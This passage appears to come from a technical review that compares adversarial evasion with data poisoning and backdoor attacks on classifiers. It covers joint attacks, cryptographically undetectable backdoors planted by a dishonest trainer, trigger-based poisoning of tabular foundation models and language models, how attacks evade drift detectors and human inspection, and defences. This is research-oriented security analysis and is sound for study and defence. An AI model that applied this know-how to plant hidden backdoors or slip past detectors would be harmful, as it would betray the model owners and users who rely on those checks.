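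No attacker can have both perfect fidelity and perfect specificity, because the classifier's output stays the same if neither the image nor the weights change. An attacker can trade one for the other, but the objective describes only what the attacker wants, not what they can access. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't reach the training pipeline can't make that trade.

### What a small change to each one buys

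Pang and colleagues solve the joint problem by alternating between two steps. They update the image with PGD while holding the weights fixed, then retrain the network on the original data mixed with copies of the altered image. The procedure usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, and traffic signs in 43 classes. The classifiers were ResNets, with 101 layers for the skin lesions and 18 for the other datasets. Their clean accuracy ranged from 88.18% on skin lesions to 99.12% on traffic signs. For each dataset, the researchers chose 1,000 test images as targets, gave each a random target class, and used the remaining test images to measure the harm to non-target images.

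Pang and colleagues report image change and damage on relative scales. An image change of 1 is the change that evasion alone needs to reach a given confidence in the target class, and damage of 1 is the damage that poisoning alone causes in reaching the same confidence. On traffic signs, allowing an image change of only 0.05 reduced the damage by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, accepting damage of 0.1 reduced the necessary image change by 0.37. They call this disproportionate trade-off the leverage effect.

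Their second finding, the amplification effect, is that changing the input and poisoning the model together achieve more than either can alone. On the skin lesions, evasion with an image change of 0.2 gave the target class a confidence of about 0.25, and poisoning with damage of 0.2 gave about 0.4. The joint attack, with the image change and the damage both held at 0.2, reached more than 0.8.

That comparison somewhat favours the joint attack, which uses both budgets while each rival uses one. Still, 0.8 is more than the sum of the two separate figures, and neither attack alone passed 0.9 on any dataset, even at a relative loss of 1. A bigger reservation is that the relative scale hides how small some of the losses are. At a required confidence of 0.9, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.27 on traffic signs. Halving a loss of 0.27 points gains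 the attacker little, because a customer would hardly notice the full loss. The reduction matters more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

An attacker can also use this trade-off to adapt to the defender's checks. On the ImageNet subset, increasing the image change from 0 to 0.35 raised the detection rates of two methods that check for unusual inputs, from 0.17 to 0.53 and from 0.16 to 0.47. The same increase lowered the detection rate of a method that checks for unusual models from 0.63 to 0.44.

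All these attacks computed a separate change for each image, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense. To make one trigger work across images, Pang and colleagues modified TrojanNN, an older attack that designs the trigger first and then retrains the network. Optimising the trigger and the network together raised the success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points for a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent. Other researchers have also combined the two kinds of attack, for example in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021).

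### The geometric argument

The four-pixel classifier illustrates amplification. Its trigger lowers the score by the brightness of pixel 4 times the size of that pixel's weight, and the example image needs a drop of more than 0.7. If either the brightness or the weight is zero, the trigger has no effect, however large the other is. A brightness of 0.9 and a weight of −0.9 lower the score by 0.81, which is enough.

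Pang and colleagues explain leverage with a geometric argument. In it, two classes are regions of space separated by a flat wall, and the target image is at a distance h from the wall. An evasion attacker moves the image through the wall, while a poisoner leaves the image in place and makes the wall bulge until it reaches the image. Other images inside the bulge change class too, so its volume measures the collateral damage. If the attacker also moves the image a fraction z of the way to the wall, the bulge needs a height of only (1 − z)h.

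The argument treats the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of values in an image. The volume of a shallow cap grows roughly as its height to the power (d + 1)/2, so the share of the damage that remains is about

(1 − z)^((d+1)/2)

Moving the image a tenth of the way removes about 15% of the damage in two dimensions and about 93% in 50 dimensions, the number Pang and colleagues use in their illustration. They prove that the relative reduction in damage is larger than the relative movement for every z between 0 and 1.

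The proof assumes two classes, a flat decision boundary with a spherical bulge, and images spread evenly inside the bulge. This geometry predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and real data seem to be less favourable to the attacker. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the formula for a shallow bulge leaves practically no damage once the image has moved 63% of the way, but in the experiment about a tenth of the damage remained at that point.

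### Universal perturbations and what only poisoning provides

Universal perturbations lie between evasion and backdoor attacks, since they reuse one pattern across inputs, as a backdoor does, but leave the network unchanged, as evasion does. In the clean four-pixel classifier, for example, darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixel 2 lowers the score of every class A image, and with a large enough budget it moves all of them into class B.

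Reusable patterns are therefore not unique to backdoors. Poisoning also lets the attacker freely choose the pattern and target class, even before the network exists. A universal perturbation depends on the network's existing weights, so pixel 4, for example, can't contribute to one while its weight is zero.

Poisoning might also give the attacker exclusive control, because a backdoor might work only for someone who has a secret key, while anyone who has the weights can search for a universal perturbation. Whether such a backdoor is possible and whether a customer could detect it are questions for cryptography.

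### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier and keeps a key. The key lets the company reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, which differ in the tester's access to the classifier.

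Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The company treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and builds a signature checker into the network. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal answer. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so testing on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An outsider who has seen many backdoored inputs still can't make a new one. However, the checker isn't hidden, so someone who inspects the weights might recognise it.

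The second construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose weights g_i are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights w_i. The predicted class is the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input values and b_i is a random shift. The company draws the g_i from a doctored distribution, so that adding the secret key to any input moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Half a cycle reverses a cosine's sign. Every term in the sum is reversed, and so is the label.

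Telling the doctored weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for quantum computers. The company can run the agreed training program on the customer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar construction for networks of ReLUs, the most common artificial neurons, assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

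The result also applies to evasion. Suppose a training method guarantees classifiers with no adversarial examples. Someone who can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. PGD and AutoAttack are efficient tests. With the signature backdoor, they would give both classifiers the same robust accuracy, because no efficient search without the key can find an input on which the two differ, even with access to the weights. Croce and Hein exposed weak defences with better searches, but that approach would not reveal this backdoor.

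The theorem is about backdoors that a dishonest trainer plants. It does not cover backdoors introduced through poisoned data or imply that honestly trained classifiers contain hidden examples of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the white-box backdoors survive further training, although they show how to make the signature backdoor survive it.

The white-box construction also does not give the company exclusive control. The key is added to the input, so anyone who has both the original and the altered version of one input can recover the key by subtraction. The lattice version has a more serious weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the backdoor, so an ordinary evasion attacker would not need it.

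### Extensions, replies and the state of the assumptions

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values usually are. The trainer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and samples a first-layer matrix that maps this pattern almost to zero. Adding the pattern to any input then hardly changes the network's output.

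No test, however much computing power it uses, can tell these weights from honest ones with more than a small advantage, and the advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. This result needs no cryptographic assumption; the lattice assumption is needed only to show that nobody but the trainer can find pairs of distant inputs with nearly identical outputs. The trainer could use such pairs to make two different inputs look alike to the network. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, so the theorem doesn't give anyone a way to make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by changing the image slightly.

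According to Bogdanov and colleagues, another extension, from 2024, covers a class of neural networks and language models but relies on program obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use, and even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks.

An attacker who only poisons labels is much less able to hide the trigger rule from a defender. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on poisoned labels teaches a network which inputs carry the trigger, then training is an efficient way to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

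Kaneko tested this on four language models, with triggers hidden in sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers in new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

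The argument does not depend on the type of network, so it also applies to image classifiers. It assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to get, and it concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned images against a secret key. The argument still narrows the threat, since the known cryptographic backdoors require control of the weights or the training randomness. A dishonest training company has that control, but a contributor of mislabelled photographs does not.

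A defender might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. The user adds a random number to one input and subtracts it from the other, which leaves the total unchanged, then runs the program on the new pair. After many repetitions, the majority answer is almost certainly right. The same approach provably neutralises backdoors when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain logical functions of the input. The correct labels for images of road signs are unlikely to be such a simple function of the pixels.

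The 2022 paper had suggested a different remedy, averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that such a trainer can also corrupt the classifier's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.

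In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, which raised doubts about the lattice assumption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the algorithm and reported in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, and that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The 2022 backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices with no special structure, so its assumption still stands. The signature backdoor is less exposed because an attacker could switch to a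 scheme based on another one-way function.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

A backdoor can also serve an honest purpose. The owner of a classifier can plant one as a watermark and later prove ownership by showing how a suspected copy responds to it. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of the following:

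- A watermark: the owner trains an accurate classifier and has ordinary-looking queries that nobody with limited computing power can answer well, even with a copy of the classifier. Somebody with enough computing power to train independently can.
- An adversarial defence: the defender trains an accurate classifier that either answers an attacker's queries with few errors or recognises that it is under attack, without raising false alarms on ordinary data.
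- A transferable attack: the attacker produces ordinary-looking queries that cause errors for every defender with a given amount of computing power, however that defender trained.

A watermark is a kind of backdoor, and a transferable attack is a kind of evasion attack. The proof sets up a game between a player who sends queries and a player who tries to answer them correctly or expose them as fake. Both players have limited computation, so the number of possible strategies is finite and the game has an equilibrium. If the answering player does well enough at equilibrium, its strategy yields a defence. Otherwise, the querying player's strategy yields a watermark or a transferable attack.

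If an attacker can use T units of computation, a defender who uses about T² units can build a defence whenever one exists under the theorem's assumptions.

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues construct a task in which a straight line divides the points of a circle into two classes. Half of the examples are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption. The attacker learns the line approximately, with an error rate of ε, picks a point very close to it and sends the point encrypted. If ε = 0.01, a defender whose classifier misclassifies 0.1% of ordinary points would misclassify about 5% of the attacker's queries. The defender can't filter out the difficult points, because their encryptions look like all the others. The task departs slightly from the theorem's setting, because an encrypted input has many valid answers.

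Głuch and colleagues prove that this dependence on cryptography is necessary. Any task with a transferable attack yields pairs of data sources that differ greatly but that no efficient test can tell apart, and such pairs are a basic ingredient of encryption. Transferable attacks are impossible on simple tasks, where the possible labelling rules have a limited VC dimension (a standard measure of how varied a set of rules is), because a defence then exists even against attackers with unlimited computation.

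The theorem does not establish which of the three cases applies to traffic signs or faces. It sets no limit on how much attackers can perturb an input, but their queries must be indistinguishable from ordinary data. A defender who notices the stickers on a stop sign and raises the alarm has therefore succeeded under the theorem, even if the classifier reads "Speed Limit 45". The cases can also overlap, because Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that allow both a watermark and a defence. Their result therefore does not imply that a defence against evasion must leave a classifier open to backdoors.

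## Side-by-side measurements of success, damage and visibility

Poisoning changes a classifier's weights, so an experimenter who runs PGD on a clean classifier and shows a trigger to a poisoned one has tested two different networks, even if they share an architecture and a dataset. A fair comparison requires training both networks in the same way, with the poisoned examples as the only difference, and running both attacks on both networks.

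| Input | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after poisoning, which gives the damage |
| Random noise within the evasion budget | Errors that any change of this size causes | The same, after poisoning |
| Evasion attack | The evasion result | Whether poisoning made evasion easier |
| Trigger | Errors that the trigger causes without a backdoor | The backdoor result |

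Researchers must also test the trigger on the clean classifier, because a large enough patch can confuse any network, even one without a backdoor. For evasion attacks, the matching control is random noise of the same size. If it changes as many labels as PGD does, the attacker gained nothing by computing a direction. Two networks trained on identical data also differ a little if they start from different random weights, so comparing one clean network with one backdoored network can't show whether a small difference comes from the backdoor.

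Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, came close to this design. For each of several kinds of trigger, they poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a network on the result, and tested the trigger on that network and on a clean one. With a BadNets patch, the clean network assigned 0.52% of images to the target class and the poisoned one assigned 99.87%, so nearly all of the patch's success came from poisoning.

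The result was very different when the trigger was a targeted PGD perturbation, computed for each image on a separate clean network. The perturbation succeeded on 74.82% of images before any poisoning and on 99.91% afterwards. About three quarters of the final success rate was therefore ordinary evasion by transfer, so the second figure alone overstates the backdoor's effect.

How much poisoning increases attack success also depends on the network used to compute the perturbation. Huang and colleagues tried four networks, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Attack success ranged from 40.89% to 75.52% on the clean classifier and from 81.57% to 96.82% on the poisoned one. Poisoning increased success by an average of 34 percentage points.

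### How the choice of measure can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. A clean classifier and a poisoned one each label 950 images correctly, 95 in each class. Under untargeted PGD, which aims for any wrong label, the clean classifier labels only 80 images correctly. The trigger makes the poisoned classifier label every image "0".

| Measure (invented numbers) | PGD, clean classifier | Trigger, poisoned classifier |
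|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attacked images | 8% | 10% |
| Correctly labelled images that get a wrong label | 870 of 950 (91.6%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Images from other classes that get the label "0" | 90 of 900 (10%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |

PGD looks slightly stronger by the first two measures. The trigger always makes the backdoored classifier answer zero, but 100 of the images really are zeros, so those answers count as correct. By the third measure the trigger is ten times as successful, but PGD wasn't set up to produce zeros, so this measure is as unfair to PGD as the first is to the trigger. Comparing accuracy under PGD with the poisoned classifier's accuracy on clean images would be even worse. In this example, accuracy under PGD falls from 95% to 8% while the poisoned classifier's clean accuracy doesn't change, which would make the backdoor look harmless.

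*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested untargeted and targeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Untargeted PGD caused many errors, but the wrong labels did not favour the backdoor's target class. Targeted PGD, aimed at that class, often reached it, but it may have exploited weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, so its success does not measure the backdoor's strength.

Backdoor attacks also succeed less often when the attacker wants a choice of targets. An evasion attacker can pick a new target for each image, whereas a BadNets attacker normally chooses one before training, and the near-perfect success rates in most backdoor papers are for a single target. Huang and colleagues tested a version with a different patch for every class, again poisoning 1% of the training images. It succeeded 94.71% of the time on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 23.6% on traffic signs (43 classes) and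 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

Some comparisons give one attack a much broader goal than the other. Saidani and Khoudour (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks And Defense Mechanisms In Deep Learning*, ran FGSM, PGD and a BadNets attack on MNIST with the same 18-layer architecture. The evasion attacks (ε = 0.3) could alter any digit, while the backdoor (90% poisoning) caused only 7s to be classified as 1s. About a tenth of MNIST digits are 7s, so even if this backdoor worked perfectly, it could lower overall accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

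### Budgets without a common unit

An evasion attacker can use the full perturbation budget ε on every input, whereas a backdoor attacker uses the poisoning budget once, on the training set. Neither budget can be converted into the other, so nobody can say whether an ε of 0.1 is larger than a poisoning rate of 1%. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem in their joint-attack experiment by measuring how much of each budget was used relative to what a single attack would need.

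Poisoning rates are not comparable even between backdoor experiments. One per cent is 500 images in a training set of 50,000 and 20 in a training set of 2,000. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning and backdoor attacks, found that success changed with dataset size even when the percentage stayed the same. Many of the attacks were also much less effective against a ResNet-18 than against other architectures.

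An experimenter could try to match the size of a backdoor trigger to the perturbation budget of an evasion attack, but whether the two match depends on how the change is measured. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, measured the changes that 20 attacks make to images from six datasets. On the 0–255 scale, a BadNets patch changed pixel values by 2.0 on average, PGD by 5.3 and FGSM by 7.6. The mean squared change was 333 for the patch, 35 for PGD and 59 for FGSM. The patch makes the smallest change by the first measure and by far the largest by the second because it alters only about 1.5% of the pixels but alters them a lot.

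### One pattern used for both attacks

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by using the same pattern as both an evasion perturbation and a trigger. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) did this in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* with malware classifiers, which label a program malicious or benign based on features such as its size or the functions it calls.

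The attacker in their experiments knew a tenth of the victim's initial training data and trained a substitute network on it. The attacker then used that network to compute one universal perturbation that made malware look benign. The perturbation could only raise feature values, since making a file larger is easy but removing parts may break it. For evasion, the attacker added the perturbation to malware and sent it to a clean network. For the backdoor, the attacker first added the same perturbation to benign programs. The victim labelled these programs correctly and retrained the network on them, so this was clean-label poisoning. The attacker then sent malware with the perturbation to the retrained network.

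The table gives the share of malware that each network labelled benign, averaged over 30 runs. The attacker added 1,000 poisoned programs to Bodmas, a set of Windows programs, and 4,000 to Androzoo, a set of Android apps.

| Limit on the change | Clean network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 of each modifiable feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, 0.5 of the range | 97.6% | 99.9% |
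| Bodmas, the full range | 100% | 100% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Androzoo, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Poisoning helped most when the perturbation was small. With larger perturbations, evasion alone already succeeded so often that poisoning could add almost nothing. In some settings poisoning made the attack less successful. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), success on Bodmas at the 0.5 limit fell from 92.5% on the clean network to 84.7% on the poisoned one.

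*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoors, describes evasion attacks that work on many inputs as less effective than backdoor triggers. Yang and colleagues did not find this. They also computed a separate perturbation for each program, and the results were similar to those with the universal one. However, they optimised their trigger to fool clean networks, which greatly favours evasion in the comparison. An arbitrary patch would have had almost no success on clean networks, as Huang and colleagues found, and any further success would have come from poisoning.

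The malware experiments were designed mainly to test the classifier together with a drift detector, a program that picks out the new files least like the training data (500 of them in most tests) for a human analyst to check. An attack succeeded only if the malware got past both. One detector, CADE, measures how far a file is from the typical member of each class. With CADE, a larger perturbation could lower the evasion attack's overall success, because the altered malware was classified as benign but no longer resembled any ordinary program.

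Adding more poisoned files could also lower the backdoor's overall success. CADE's autoencoder has to reconstruct each training file, and it had too little room near the typical benign program to keep many poisoned files apart, so it learned to place files with the trigger further away, where they looked unusual. For both attacks, the budget that works best against a classifier alone may be too large when the classifier is paired with a detector.

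### Ten poisoned rows among 2,000

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on models that classify records of network traffic as malicious or benign. Two of the three models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which their developers train once on a large collection of tables. A user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without changing its weights. The third, XGBoost, is a conventional model that learns a set of decision trees from its training rows.

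The data came from two public collections. CIC-IDS2017 contains general network traffic, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it from botnets. The researchers deleted duplicate rows, which made up about 41% of N-BaIoT. They also dropped eight features that could separate the classes almost perfectly on their own. Each trial used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and they ran five trials for every setting.

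The backdoor attack set certain features of some context rows to a fixed high value and labelled those rows benign. It then gave malicious test rows the same feature values. With ten poisoned rows, or 0.5% of the context, TabPFN-2.5 labelled 95.9% of the triggered malicious rows benign on CIC-IDS2017, and TabICL 99.7%. On N-BaIoT the figures were 100% and 99.7%. With 2% or more of the CIC-IDS2017 context poisoned, both models labelled every triggered malicious row benign, and even at 20% their accuracy on clean rows stayed above 99.8%. Moving the trigger to other features never lowered the success rate below 91.7%.

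Wrong labels without a trigger had much less effect. TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, and TabICL 88.2%, after 20% of the CIC-IDS2017 context rows were relabelled from malicious to benign. Selecting context rows to favour those closest to the opposite class, with labels and features unchanged, had no systematic effect on accuracy.

To test evasion, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities, ran 50-step PGD on the imitation, and tried the altered rows on the real model. They also tested rows altered with random noise drawn from the same range. The table shows PGD's advantage over random noise, in percentage points. The budget ε is measured in standard deviations of each feature.

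| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.2 | 54.3 at ε = 0.3 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.5 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.5 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.3 | 52.0 at ε = 0.1 |

The noise control matters most for TabICL on CIC-IDS2017. At ε = 0.5, PGD changed many of its predictions, but noise changed nearly as many, so the raw evasion rate mostly measured how fragile the model was. On N-BaIoT at the same budget, PGD changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions and noise changed 26.1%. The control is lenient because the noise takes any value between −ε and ε, which changes each feature by half the budget on average, while PGD tends to push features to the limit. Noise of size ε with random signs would have been a stricter test.

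The backdoor was allowed much larger feature changes than the evasion attacks, which makes its success rate of 96% to 100% hard to compare with their advantage of 38 to 54 points. The trigger set its features to 10 standard deviations above the mean, 20 times the largest evasion budget, and a check for extreme values would probably catch it. The researchers also tested triggers that added as little as 0.25 standard deviations, which would match the evasion budgets better, but they give no separate success rates for these. The evasion rate also counts every changed prediction, including benign rows reclassified as malicious, which don't help an intruder.

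The backdoor attacker also needs a different kind of access. The poisoned rows sit in the context table that the user supplies at prediction time, which serves as the model's training data. Someone who can write to that table can plant the backdoor without changing the model's weights, and replacing the table removes the backdoor. The evasion attacker only needs to send queries and see the output probabilities.

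XGBoost labelled none of the triggered malicious rows benign, but this does not show that it resists backdoors, because the researchers trained it only on clean rows for this test. The result is a control, showing that the trigger alone does not fool a clean tree model. In earlier work the researchers cite, poisoned training data planted strong backdoors in XGBoost. The paper does not report the corresponding control for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which would test their response to the trigger with no poisoned rows in the context. Evasion is the only attack tested on equal terms across all three models, and it worked on all of them.

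### Simple classifiers, and the missing JSMA

Backdoors can also be planted in classifiers much simpler than deep networks or foundation models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) poisoned logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. The first two add up weighted pixels, like the four-pixel classifier, and the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The study used 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and the target was class 0.

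At poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the trigger succeeded on between 96.67% and 100% of test images from other classes. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% made little difference to success, which was already close to 100% at 5%. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine at 20% poisoning. Giving 20% of the MNIST training images random wrong labels, with no trigger, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.05 points. The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets and was also the easiest to backdoor, with a success rate of 100% on MNIST at every poisoning rate.

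Khan and Abusaqer did not test the trigger on the clean classifiers. This probably matters little for MNIST, because the corner is almost always dark and a linear classifier learns next to nothing about pixels that never vary. It may matter more for the clothing images, where the clothing sometimes reaches the edge. The two linear classifiers also used standardised pixels, each divided by its standard deviation. A corner pixel that is lit in only a few training images has a tiny standard deviation, so turning it fully white produces a huge standardised value, which could change a clean classifier's answer.

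In a companion study, *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and 20-step PGD on a small convolutional network that classified 98.63% of clean MNIST digits correctly. They report accuracy under attack, and the last column of the table converts the PGD figures into approximate success rates, meaning the share of originally correct classifications that the attack made wrong.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Approximate PGD success rate |
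|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 99.6% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the backdoor rates, even though both studies use MNIST. One study attacked a convolutional network and the other attacked linear models and a forest. Any wrong label counted as success for the evasion attacks, whereas the backdoor had to produce class 0. The comparison would also depend on ε, because PGD's success rate is far below the backdoor's at ε = 0.05 and level with it at 0.30. The backdoor's white square changes nine pixels by up to 1.0, more than three times the largest ε.

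JSMA would be a more natural match for such a trigger because it also changes only a few pixels. In its original experiments it changed about 32 per MNIST digit, compared with nine for the white square. An experimenter could limit both attacks to the same number of pixels and give them the same target class, but JSMA is missing from nearly every experiment that tests evasion and backdoors together. Huang and colleagues used PGD, Nassiri and colleagues a version of PGD, and Yang and colleagues a universal perturbation. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), another malware study, includes FGSM among its methods. The 20 attacks in *Hide and Seek* do not include JSMA either. Researchers still run JSMA alongside FGSM and PGD in studies of evasion alone, so there is no measured backdoor success rate on the same classifier to compare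 with JSMA's rate on MNIST.

### What people notice

Liu and colleagues also asked computer science students at three institutions to look for the attacks. The students filled in 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs of images, and gave 30,369 answers. The images came from ten evasion and ten backdoor attacks on six datasets: small photographs, traffic signs, ImageNet pictures and three sets of coloured digits. Evasion attacks that need a preset limit could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

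The students worked under three conditions. Some saw each altered image next to its original and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. A third group judged single images without seeing any clean examples. The researchers mixed in unaltered images to measure false alarms.

| Share of images flagged | Next to the original | With clean examples | No reference |
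|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, average | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| WaNet (warped images) | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Unaltered images (false alarms) | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

When the students saw each altered image beside the original, they noticed noise-based evasion at this common budget 62.0% of the time and patch backdoors 92.7% of the time. When they had only clean examples for reference, they noticed them 49.4% and 89.0% of the time. Perturbations in the style of FGSM and PGD were easiest to see on plain backgrounds and hardest to see in detailed ImageNet pictures. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, was the hardest evasion attack to see. The students noticed it in 23.3% of side-by-side comparisons.

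Visibility depended more on whether an attack used a patch than on whether it was a backdoor or an evasion attack. Only Carlini and Wagner's attack was harder to spot beside the original than WaNet, a backdoor attack. Another backdoor used an Instagram colour filter as its trigger. The students noticed the filter 98.6% of the time beside the original but only 33% to 39% of the time without it, since a filtered photograph looks normal on its own. They noticed backdoors that used faint noise as a trigger 70% to 80% of the time, more often than evasion attacks that used noise. The backdoors' noise was stronger because a network has to learn the trigger as a reliable feature.

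With clean examples for reference, the students flagged 17.8% of WaNet images and 12.46% of unaltered ones, so they could hardly tell a warped image from a normal one. The third group, which had no reference images, had a detection rate 6 percentage points higher than the second group's, but its false-alarm rate was 11 points higher. It flagged more images of both kinds and was slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion, based on the higher detection rate, that people without reference images are not weaker inspectors.

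The side-by-side condition is also more realistic for poisoned training data than for evasion. The owner of a training set might have the original images and could compare them with a returned copy. A road-sign classifier in a moving car has no original to compare with the picture it has just taken, so the conditions without the original are closer to real use for evasion, and also for backdoor triggers at test time. The students also knew to look for alterations, which drivers and customers usually don't.

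Even a visible trigger may go unseen in a large dataset. In the side-by-side condition, the median time for 20 pairs was 91 seconds. At that pace, one person would need about 63 hours to check a training set of 50,000 images against the originals. If 1% of the images were poisoned, that person would come across one about every seven and a half minutes.

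## Experiments on how long each attack lasts and what removes it

A defender who misses the altered images may still be able to remove the attack later by repairing or replacing the classifier. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call backdoors exceptionally dangerous partly because they persist throughout a model's lifetime. An attack can persist across many inputs, over time, or after retraining, and backdoors compare differently with evasion attacks in each of these senses.

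Persistence over inputs means that one pattern works on many images, as triggers and universal perturbations do. A trigger can still fail if it is moved. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved a BadNets patch after training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not in the bottom corners. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the responses did not follow this pattern.

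Backdoors and adversarial examples are more alike in how long they last than the usual description suggests. A backdoor stays in the weights for as long as the owner keeps using them, and an adversarial sticker that fools a classifier today will still fool it next year if nobody changes the weights.

The attacks differ most in whether retraining removes them. If the owner retrains the network from random weights, using clean data and untampered software, the new network has no learned response to the trigger. Retraining the four-pixel classifier without the poisoned copies leaves w₄ at zero, so lighting the fourth pixel has no effect. However, the example image still scores 0.7, and FGSM still flips its classification at any ε above 0.2, because ordinary training produces that weakness each time.

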